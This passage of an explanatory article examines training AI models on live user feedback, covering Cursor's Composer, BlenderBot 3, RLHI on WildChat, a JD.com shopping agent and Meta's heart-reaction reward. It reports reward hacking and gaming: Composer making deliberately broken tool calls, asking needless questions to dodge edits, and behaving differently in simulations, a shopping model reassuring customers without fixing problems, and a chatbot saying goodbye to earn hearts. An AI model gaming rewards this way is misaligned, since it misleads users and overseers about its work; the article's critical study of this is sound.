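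Acceptance also depends on the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to accept more of the new ones. If a developer accepts nearly everything, a pooled system trains the shared model on many positive rewards that contain little information about quality.

Outsiders have tried the method, but without Cursor's user feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a reproduction that lacked enough real users, so another language model graded the completions from 0 to 10. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above the score of a model about twenty times its size. This confirms that the training procedure can raise a score, but it is only weak evidence that programmers would have found the code better, because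 the grades came from a model rather than from people using the completions in their work.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent. A programmer asks for a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code, often over many steps. It learns most of its abilities from simulated tasks in copies of real software projects. Cursor then continues training it on live use, a process the company calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

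The case for live training is that users are harder to simulate than their computers. A model may also learn to treat simulations differently. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation.

Jackson and colleagues described the training cycle in March 2026. Software in the editor first turns users' actions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, computes rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through evaluations and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

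One of these evaluations is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, based on a request of 390 characters. Public benchmarks for fixing bugs have longer, more explicit requests and typically require changing 7 to 10 lines. CursorBench is therefore a fairly demanding test to pass, but it can only catch faults that appear when the model attempts its tasks.

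Live feedback is harder to learn from than simulated feedback. In a simulation, the developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 times and reinforce the attempts that beat the average. A user gives one request and sees one attempt, so a bad outcome could mean the model did poorly or the task was hard. Cursor needs large batches of data to average out this noise. The model also has to be good before live training starts, since people won't keep using a bad one. The live stage is "the cherry on top", according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer.

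Cursor reports these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are modest gains. If 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that down to 9.7%. Cursor didn't publish the starting rates or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

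Cursor has also kept the exact reward secret. Cassano told Sequoia Capital only that Cursor looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. ZenML's *reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools* summarises a conversation in which Cursor's team discussed possible signals, including whether code stays after the user accepts it, whether the user switches to another model, and whether they leave Cursor altogether, which is a measure of retention.

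### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor has described two cases in which Composer learned to raise its reward without doing better work.

Composer calls tools to read files or run terminal commands, and sometimes a call is invalid. Cursor at first threw these examples out of the training data, which has the same effect on the weights as giving them a reward of zero. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. A proper attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and an invalid call earns 0. Every penalty for a failed attempt makes attempts less likely and the alternatives, including invalid calls, more likely.

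Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Jackson and colleagues write that it did so deliberately, but the training arithmetic would produce this behaviour without any intention. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, but don't explain how they noticed it.

In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of the questions were useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Staff monitoring the percentage of responses that contained edits saw it falling steeply. They changed the reward function, and the percentage stabilised.

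Tab's example reward also gives zero when Tab suggests nothing, which works well because the programmer keeps typing. But Composer's users have asked for something, so doing nothing is often a failure.

A company that watched only the quality of edits could have mistaken this failure for progress. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and Composer's edits persist 90% of the time, while the other 40 are risky and its edits persist half the time. If it attempts everything, 74% of its edits persist. If it asks a question instead of attempting each risky edit, it makes only 60 edits, of which 54, or 90%, persist. The persistence rate rises by 16 points, but users get 20 fewer edits they wanted to keep.

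The evaluations before each release may not catch this kind of drift either. Cursor tests how its models handle ambiguous requests and whether they edit code when a user has only asked a question. But a check for significant regressions can pass many small changes in a row, and with a new version every five hours, those changes add up quickly.

### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step from the logging software to the reward calculation can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be noticed. In a simulation, it just produces a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and react when they can't, so each attempted hack in effect alerts developers to a flaw in the training system.

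This is partly true, because a person who asks for an edit and gets a pointless question knows immediately that something is wrong, while a simulation may contain nobody who would object. But users' reactions didn't correct the model in either case. Cursor was discarding the examples of Composer's broken calls, which would otherwise have counted against the model. When Composer asked needless questions, any annoyance this caused affected the reward too little to stop the decline in editing. Staff had to find the gap and change the reward.

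The argument is also conditional, since Jackson and colleagues write that raising the reward leads to a better model by definition "if our reward truly captures what users want". That's correct, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what they want.

Developers can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives two examples from artificial tasks, such as rewriting a feature that an AI agent had deleted from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools, without help from users. Cursor's reports on Composer give no example of a hack that users exposed and monitoring would have missed.

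So the claim holds for failures that users notice quickly and that Cursor records as bad. It's much weaker for a security hole or a test that passes because it checks nothing. Live training could make the average failure harder to spot, since it removes only the ones that people object to.

### Longer tasks and newer models

When Jackson and colleagues wrote about Composer, it typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected agents to work for longer in the background, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. Cassano likewise expected Cursor would eventually have to lengthen its update cycle. With a longer cycle, Cursor would also catch some of the delayed faults it misses with a five-hour one.

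It's unclear how much Cursor relies on live training now. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Semafor's *spacex wins big with cursor* puts the price at $60 billion and treats Cursor's data as a major part of what SpaceX was buying. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, published the same month, attributes that model's abilities to curated data and training on a wide range of agent tasks. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* describes a longer training run weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions rewards from live users or gives A/B results like those for Composer 1.5.

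But the general approach has spread. GitHub says it used reinforcement learning and continuous updates for the Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit.

### Is code that people keep good code?

Acceptance is a weak test of quality because people often accept code and then change it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls the initial acceptance rate misleading for this reason. It proposes counting a suggestion only if the user doesn't delete it and edits less than half of it, and 49.1% of Lightspeed's suggestions met that standard. GitHub now reports both kinds of measure, and according to its *The road to better completions*, a new Copilot model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of characters that users accepted and kept by 20%.

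Persistence is the better of the two measures, but it can undervalue some suggestions and overvalue others. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of Copilot, points out that a suggestion a programmer uses as a template and rewrites may be worth more than an obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. Code can also persist because nobody has looked at it closely, or because other code depends on it.

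The best evidence on long-term quality comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by 30%, and the code became 41% more complex. He, Miller and colleagues found that both increases lasted and slowed later work.

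The study shows that developers can accept a lot of code into their projects and be worse off for it later, and a reward that arrives within hours would have counted much of that code as a success. It doesn't measure the effect of live training, because these projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before the company published its results on Tab and Composer, and their developers could choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

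Cursor's reported metrics measure the programmer's own skill even less directly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, observes that two people can produce the same AI-assisted code while one is practising and the other is avoiding practice. The logs would show the same accepted code for both.

How much people learn with AI help seems to depend on whether they delegate the work or stay engaged with it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional engineers learned a new software library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who didn't, and weren't significantly faster. Learning suffered most among engineers who delegated the work to the AI, while those who stayed engaged kept more of what they learned. The engineers chose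 their own way of working, though, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect differences in the people themselves.

Other studies are less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. AI help had a small positive effect on exam performance, 0.14 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.47. Three of the studies let students use AI in the exam, which significantly affected the results. AI coding tools therefore don't reliably make people worse programmers, but there's no good evidence that they generally make people better ones.

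Many professionals want working software rather than a lesson, so it's reasonable to leave the user's skill out of the reward for them. The omission matters more for beginners. If a beginner asks Composer to explain an error and then fixes it alone, Composer has made no edit that could persist. If Composer fixes the error itself, the edit probably stays in the code, which raises the part of the reward that comes from edits.

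## Learning from what users say in conversation

When a programmer deletes a suggestion, Cursor learns that it was unwanted but not why. Chatbot users often explain what would have been better, for example by replying that they asked for at least 2,000 words or want the same email in a more formal tone. These replies are hard to turn into useful changes to the model's weights, because many are ambiguous, some are mistaken and a few are malicious.

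### BlenderBot 3

In an early attempt to learn from users' conversations, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the site collected feedback. Visitors accepted terms that let Meta release selected conversations for research, and they could untick a box to stop a conversation being recorded. A thumbs-down opened a short list of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude". The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches, not continuously.

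At the time, written comments were not very useful for training. In a trial with paid participants, Meta compared several kinds of feedback on a smaller model. Training on written comments raised the share of good responses from 49.3% to 51.3%, while training on corrections to the specific step that had failed, such as a bad web search query, raised it to 56.7%. For the successor, BlenderBot 3x, Meta used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the reasons users ticked, but not the written comments.

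*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the site collected 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. About 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot. In those conversations, paid reviewers rated 45.5% of the humans' messages and 77.2% of the bot's as good. Training a small version of the model to imitate everything people typed made it worse.

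Even the sincere feedback was unreliable. Reviewers approved of 53% of the responses that users had marked as nonsensical. They approved of 90% of the responses users liked and 82.5% of those nobody had rated, so a like added little information. A reward model trained on about 94,000 user reactions matched the reviewers' verdicts 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings too often disagreed with a model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 23,000 paid judgements reached 88.8%.

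BlenderBot 3x learned from a reward model that combined user reactions, paid judgements and existing safety datasets. Reviewers rated 94.4% of its responses as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Visitors to the site gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its responses, compared with 2.12% for BlenderBot 3. Users contributed to this improvement mainly by supplying realistic conversations, while Meta relied heavily on paid reviewers to decide which responses the model should imitate.

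### Hostile users

A few hostile users can corrupt a shared model for everyone. A companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), measured the damage in an extreme case. When half the contributors were trolls, the error rate of a model trained to recognise unsafe messages rose from 4% to 31%. Shuster and colleagues report that the best defence reduced it to 12%. It examined each contributor's whole record as well as each message, since trolls tend to reoffend.

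This defence treats disagreement as a sign of bad faith, so it could also discard feedback from sincere people with unusual needs, who are among those a developer learns most from.

### Rewriting an answer from the user's reply

By 2025, language models could read complaints well enough to make written comments useful. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduced Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). The paper used WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

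In WildChat, 26.5% of user messages repeated a request with some feedback. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction, since satisfied people tend to leave. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were repeated requests with feedback. A developer who rewarded long conversations would therefore reward many in which the user had to keep correcting the chatbot.

How much feedback researchers find depends on what they count as feedback. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that 38% of follow-up messages contain some. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found it in only 18% of follow-ups in the same collection. Jin and colleagues count a request for twenty more ideas, this time creative ones, as feedback on the first twenty. That seems reasonable, but people also ask for more when they're pleased.

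One version of RLHI trains on rewritten answers. A language model finds a reply that contains feedback, and the model in training revises its earlier answer accordingly. This gives a pair of answers, in which the rewrite counts as better than the original. A language model also summarises the user's past messages as a persona, a list of up to five points about how the person likes to be answered. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs. For each pair it tries to increase

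log σ( β × [ log(π(new) / π₀(new)) − log(π(old) / π₀(old)) ] )

Here π(new) and π(old) are the probabilities the model assigns to the rewrite and the original, given the conversation and persona. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Before training starts, both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the bracket equals log 4 and σ rises to 0.8.

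The other version of RLHI also works when the user gives no feedback. The model generates 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them, taking the user's persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair. If a user's history shows that they like statistics, answers with statistics should score higher.

Jin and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using the last five conversations from each of 100 WildChat users. They used OpenAI's o3 model to judge whether the new answer or ChatGPT's original would suit the user better.

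| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites based on the feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% |

Training on the rewrites gained 19.5 points. But training on new answers written without the feedback gained 13.8, so what users said accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The persona added 3.4 points to the overall result. It made a bigger difference when o3 judged only how well the answers fitted the user's persona, raising the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%.

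None of the 100 users saw the new answers. The o3 model inferred their preferences from their old messages, much as the training method did. Ten human participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 73% to 74% of the time, but they were judging other people's conversations. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training data with Llama's, so a user's complaint may refer to a fault that Llama's answer doesn't have.

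In a separate reasoning test, simulated users pointed out the first wrong step in 10,000 flawed maths solutions, without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

All of this used a fixed dataset. Jin and colleagues believe that letting a deployed model keep learning from its own conversations would bring major further gains, but they didn't test this. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since built software that updates a personal agent from its user's replies and corrections while the agent is in use.

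### The importance of filtering

RLHI discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original answer, along with pairs that seem to come from poor prompts. With these filters, training on rewrites gained 23.4 points in the test on WildChat users and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without them. (The paper's main results imply filtered gains of about 22 points on both.) Most of the benefit therefore depended on a reward model trained on other data.

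This may explain why other attempts have had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained two smaller models directly on the rewrites. With WildChat data, one of the smaller models scored 6.86 on short questions, compared with 6.38 after training on answers written without the feedback. On longer, harder questions, using the feedback lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

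Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both rewrites and reward models. Their method compares the probability of each word in the original answer before and after the model has seen the user's reply:

learning signal = log( probability after the reply / probability before it )

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the model gives one of the extra words a probability of 40% before seeing the complaint and 10% after, the signal for that word is log(0.10/0.40), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from the user's message.

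Training on conversations selected for containing feedback raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on a random sample raised it to 50.7%, but performance on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly. So users' replies can be useful without a separate judge, but the gains are much smaller. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish benign from hostile feedback.

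Filtering matters most for safety, because people complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the 186,000 examples they were assembling to train a reward model. The model ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time with the corrections, but only 28.5% of the time without them. Liu and colleagues found a related problem with praise, which some users give to encourage a model that is complying with a harmful request.

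But a filter can also throw out good corrections. If a reward model has learned to prefer long answers, it may reject a short rewrite that the user wanted.

### Many users or much data

Jin and colleagues also tested whether having more users helps even when the amount of data stays the same. They trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people who each contributed a little, and another on a similar amount of data from ten people. The model trained on more people won more often and improved faster as the data grew.

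Peng and colleagues found the same with reward models. They built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the dataset with more users gave a better reward model at every size they tried.

This is good evidence that pooling data from many users helps for reasons beyond the amount of data. A single heavy user keeps asking for similar things, so their hundredth conversation probably adds less than a new user's first. The comparison with ten users is harder to interpret, though, because people with that many conversations may be unusual in other ways.

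More users also bring more disagreement. Among 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 50% preferred full answers and 36% preferred concise ones. They also found that 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted something a beginner could follow. A shared model that learned only the majority's preferences would get worse for everyone else. Personas are a way to avoid this, because the shared model can learn to adapt its answers to a description of the person.

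### Shopping on JD.com

Shopping offers a harder test, since a purchase shows whether the customer found something worth paying for. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs of real customers talking to Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. The logs included 7,001 sessions that ended in a purchase, from about 6,700 customers, and 8,249 replies with usable feedback, from about 6,000. Only 673 of those replies were explicit criticisms of the assistant for ignoring a stated requirement. In 5,413, the customer added a requirement that the assistant could have worked out.

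Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. In the first, they rewarded it for ranking the customer's purchase near the top. In the second, they used a copy of the model that was given the customer's next message to teach a copy that wasn't.

| Training | Purchased item ranked first | Complaint resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
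| Replies | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then replies | 42.1% | 60.2% |

The model learned what to recommend from customers' purchases and how to answer from their replies. This supports the idea that what people say contains information missing from what they do. But the test was offline, so no customers responded to the retrained model. Instead, another language model judged whether each new answer resolved the complaint.

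One of the paper's examples shows why that matters. A customer wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day, and the assistant listed several that would arrive the next day. The retrained model assured the customer that its choices supported fast delivery, and the judge counted the problem as resolved. But at least two of the outfits appear to be ones the first answer had marked as arriving the next day. If so, the model had learned to reassure the customer without fixing the problem, and a real customer would have discovered this when the order arrived late.

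### Merging experience across copies

Some writers think learning from use could matter far more than these modest gains suggest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. A human employee becomes more valuable as they learn the details of a job over months, while a language model mostly starts each task afresh. But if AI systems could learn on the job, copies doing different work could combine what they learned, which people can't do. Patel argues that one system would in effect be learning every job in the world, and that this might produce something like superintelligence without further advances in algorithms.

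The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton make a related case in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), they expect AI to move beyond learning only from human data and to learn from its own interactions and observations. Jin and colleagues present RLHI as part of that shift, arguing that an assistant's experience consists largely of dealing with people.

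Patel's timing has drawn objections from both sides. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agrees that continual learning isn't solved but expects faster progress than Patel does. More sceptical critics say continual learning won't be enough if models need thousands of times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing. Pooling experience partly addresses this, because a million copies can gather a lot of it on common tasks. It helps much less with the habits of one office, which only a few copies will ever encounter.

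Merging may also damage what a model already knows. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces this problem to 1989 research showing that successive updates to shared weights could overwrite earlier knowledge. An AI agent can avoid this by keeping its memories and skills outside the weights and leaving the weights unchanged. Copies could still share those notes, but each would have to find the relevant ones among everything the others had written.

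The evidence so far supports a weaker version of Patel's argument. Pooling lets one model benefit from many people's corrections, and variety helps. But the experiments taught models to answer better, which is much less than learning a profession. The largest gains also needed a separate judge of what was worth learning, and nobody has a judge that good for most jobs.

### Where the conversations come from

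BlenderBot's visitors and WildChat's contributors used services built partly to collect research data. Most people who use commercial chatbots want help, and whether their conversations are pooled depends largely on a default setting.

Before August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumer conversations. That month, it asked users of its free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already on. It keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training and normally for 30 days if not. The change did not apply to business customers.

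The other large companies also trained on consumer conversations by default as of late 2025, though companies often revise their data policies. OpenAI let ChatGPT users turn this off in their settings, and it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months unless the user chose otherwise, but it kept them for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them. Meta gave Americans no setting comparable to OpenAI's for opting out of training.

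Opting out or deleting a chat can keep it out of future training, but neither removes what a model has already learned from it. The exemption for businesses also limits the merging that Patel describes. An AI system that does a company's accounts gathers the kind of experience he has in mind, but the company's contract will usually keep that experience out of the pool.

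## Meta AI and the heart reaction

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a message to attach a heart. This reaction is much simpler than a written complaint, which can show a developer what was wrong with an answer but which somebody has to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to earn more hearts. Developers usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but Meta's researchers thought ordinary users might want something else.

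The most heavily trained version got 28% more hearts. It also said "bye" about four times as often.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They concede that choosing one often begins with "vibes". They checked the link by comparing new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14. They controlled for several factors, including the number of prompts each person sent on the first day.

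If a user's share of messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, their odds of coming back were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 30% of new users normally return, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%.

Ten points is a very large difference for a reaction that people give to about 0.1% of messages. A 28% increase in hearts adds only 0.028 points to that share, so even if hearts made people return, the increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. Hearts are therefore useful mainly as evidence of something else, such as enjoyment. The comparison can't show that a model trained to attract hearts will be more enjoyable, because people who already like the chatbot probably leave more hearts and come back more.

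### A reward model built from rare reactions

With one heart per thousand messages, a model that always predicted "no heart" would be 99.9% accurate but useless. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. If the 100,000 messages with hearts were all different, Meta needed about 100 million messages to find them.

Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's response, and a label y, which was 1 for a heart and 0 for none. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, learned to estimate the probability p of a heart by reducing

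loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

If the model predicts a 2% chance of a heart, a message without one adds 0.02 to the loss and a message with one adds 3.9, so failing to predict a heart produces a much larger correction. Han and colleagues call the finished reward model P[Love].

P[Love] scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. But the two messages usually come from different conversations, so P[Love] can do well just by detecting the kind of conversation in which people leave hearts. For training, it has to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt, which is harder.

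Han and colleagues tested whether the first ability carries over to the second. They randomly discarded one answer from each pair in a public dataset and trained a reward model on what remained. Its accuracy at choosing the better of two answers was only 3% lower than with full pairs, which is reassuring about the lack of direct comparisons. But the dataset's labels recorded which answer somebody preferred, so the test couldn't reveal a bias towards the moments when people feel like leaving a heart.

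P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style. It gave low scores to some proper refusals too, since users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they left the data unfiltered and relied on a separate reward for safety.

### Combining three rewards

Meta then trained a larger model, Llama 3 70B, on three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from annotators' judgements and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

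For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, a reward model scored them, and the training program used the best one to update the weights. Each reward had its own set of prompts, which Han and colleagues found important because a reward model works best on prompts like those it learned from. But this also meant that answers scored on hearts were not also scored on helpfulness. A cheerful goodbye could get the top score even if it ignored the question, and the helpfulness reward could discourage this only indirectly, through its own prompts.

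Picking the best of four can quickly multiply a rare habit. Suppose 0.72% of answers contain "bye", scattered at random, and P[Love] always prefers them. The chance that at least one answer in four contains the word is

1 − (1 − 0.0072)⁴ = 2.8%

So one round of selection could almost quadruple the rate. (The aggressive version also reached 2.8%, but that is a coincidence, because real training repeats the selection many times and goodbyes don't always win.)

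### The penalty for drift

Repeated selection could eventually turn the model into something very different, so Meta also applied the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures that movement, is

KL = Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The divergence is large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave.

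If training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Suppose the starting model responds to some prompt with a goodbye 1% of the time and a follow-up question 99% of the time, and the goodbye earns one more point of reward. With β = 1, goodbyes rise to 2.7%. With β = 0.5 they rise to 6.9%, and with β = 0.2 to 60%. Goodbyes become more common at any setting, because the reward still favours them.

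The penalty is also small for rare habits. If we count only whether an answer contains "bye", going from 0.72% to 2.8% of answers adds 0.017 to the divergence, about the same as raising a common habit from 50% to 59%.

An experiment with image generators supports this view of the penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the penalty mainly changed how long reward hacking took to appear. Once models trained with and without it reached similar rewards, they had similar faults. Combining several rewards delayed the faults and made them milder, but the faults could still become dominant if training went on long enough.

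### Predicting hearts before release

Before training on P[Love], Han and colleagues checked whether it could predict hearts in live use. They used it to score ten versions of Meta's chat model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with changes in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, along with other checks, to block releases likely to get fewer hearts.

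However, Meta had not directly trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. Training on P[Love] favours answers that it scores too highly, so a correlation found beforehand may break down. The correlation held up reasonably well here. The average P[Love] score was 18% higher than the baseline for the moderate version and 33% higher for the aggressive one, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively. But P[Love] predicted only the number of hearts, and users can give hearts to poor answers.

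### The A/B test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table includes these results and those from offline tests of helpfulness and safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
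| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The moderate version received 97 extra hearts per million prompts. Han and colleagues report that this gain is statistically significant (p = 0.034), but their test treats every prompt as independent. One user may send many prompts, and some people leave hearts freely while others never do, so a million prompts contain less information than a million independent ones would.

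If each user sends m prompts, and the reactions of the same user have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The moderate version's 9.7% increase would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level if the variance were 17% larger. With ten prompts per user, a within-user correlation of 0.02 would be enough to raise the variance that much. The aggressive version's 28% increase would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large. So the aggressive version's increase is almost certainly real, but the moderate version's could be noise.

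Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed.

### Why the model said goodbye

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. P[Love]'s input doesn't include what happens after a response, so a farewell is a useful clue that the user is about to leave and may add a heart. But a farewell is usually a result of the conversation ending, so saying goodbye to someone who still needs help doesn't make them satisfied.

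Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, when a user greeted the chatbot, the baseline asked how they were, while the heart-trained version said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's messages were unclear.

Goodbyes probably explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more messages containing "bye" per million responses. If those messages got hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Much of the rest may have come from the more cheerful tone. The tone is harder to judge than the goodbyes, because some users may really have preferred it.

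Han and colleagues say they saw reward hacking in the aggressive version but not in the moderate one, which did not repeat its goodbyes in the same way. But the moderate version had more than half of the aggressive version's increase in goodbyes and about the same drop in follow-up questions. The greeting example also comes from a set of comparisons between the moderate version and the baseline. The lower weight seems to have made the problem less obvious without removing it.

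Meta had picked hearts partly because they predicted that users would return, but training on them made the chatbot quicker to end conversations. Han and colleagues don't report how the A/B test affected retention or conversation length. A chatbot that says goodbye in response to a greeting is failing to do its job, even though shorter conversations can be good for users and some companion apps make it hard to leave.

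### The cost to helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues write that their method produced up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". But in their own results, helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The differences between scores are more meaningful. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 is small. Under the usual formula for reward models trained on pairs of answers, it means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 corresponds to about 56%, which is a large enough loss to matter.

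Safety got worse in both versions, with 13 or 14 more violations per 1,000 test prompts. The moderate version also wrongly refused 11 fewer requests per 1,000, so some of its extra violations may have occurred because it answered more often. The reduction in wrong refusals might justify the decline in safety.

The 28% gain came from the aggressive version, which lost the most helpfulness, while the moderate version roughly maintained it. Han and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off elsewhere in the paper and say it seems unavoidable with a fixed training budget.

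### Proposed remedies

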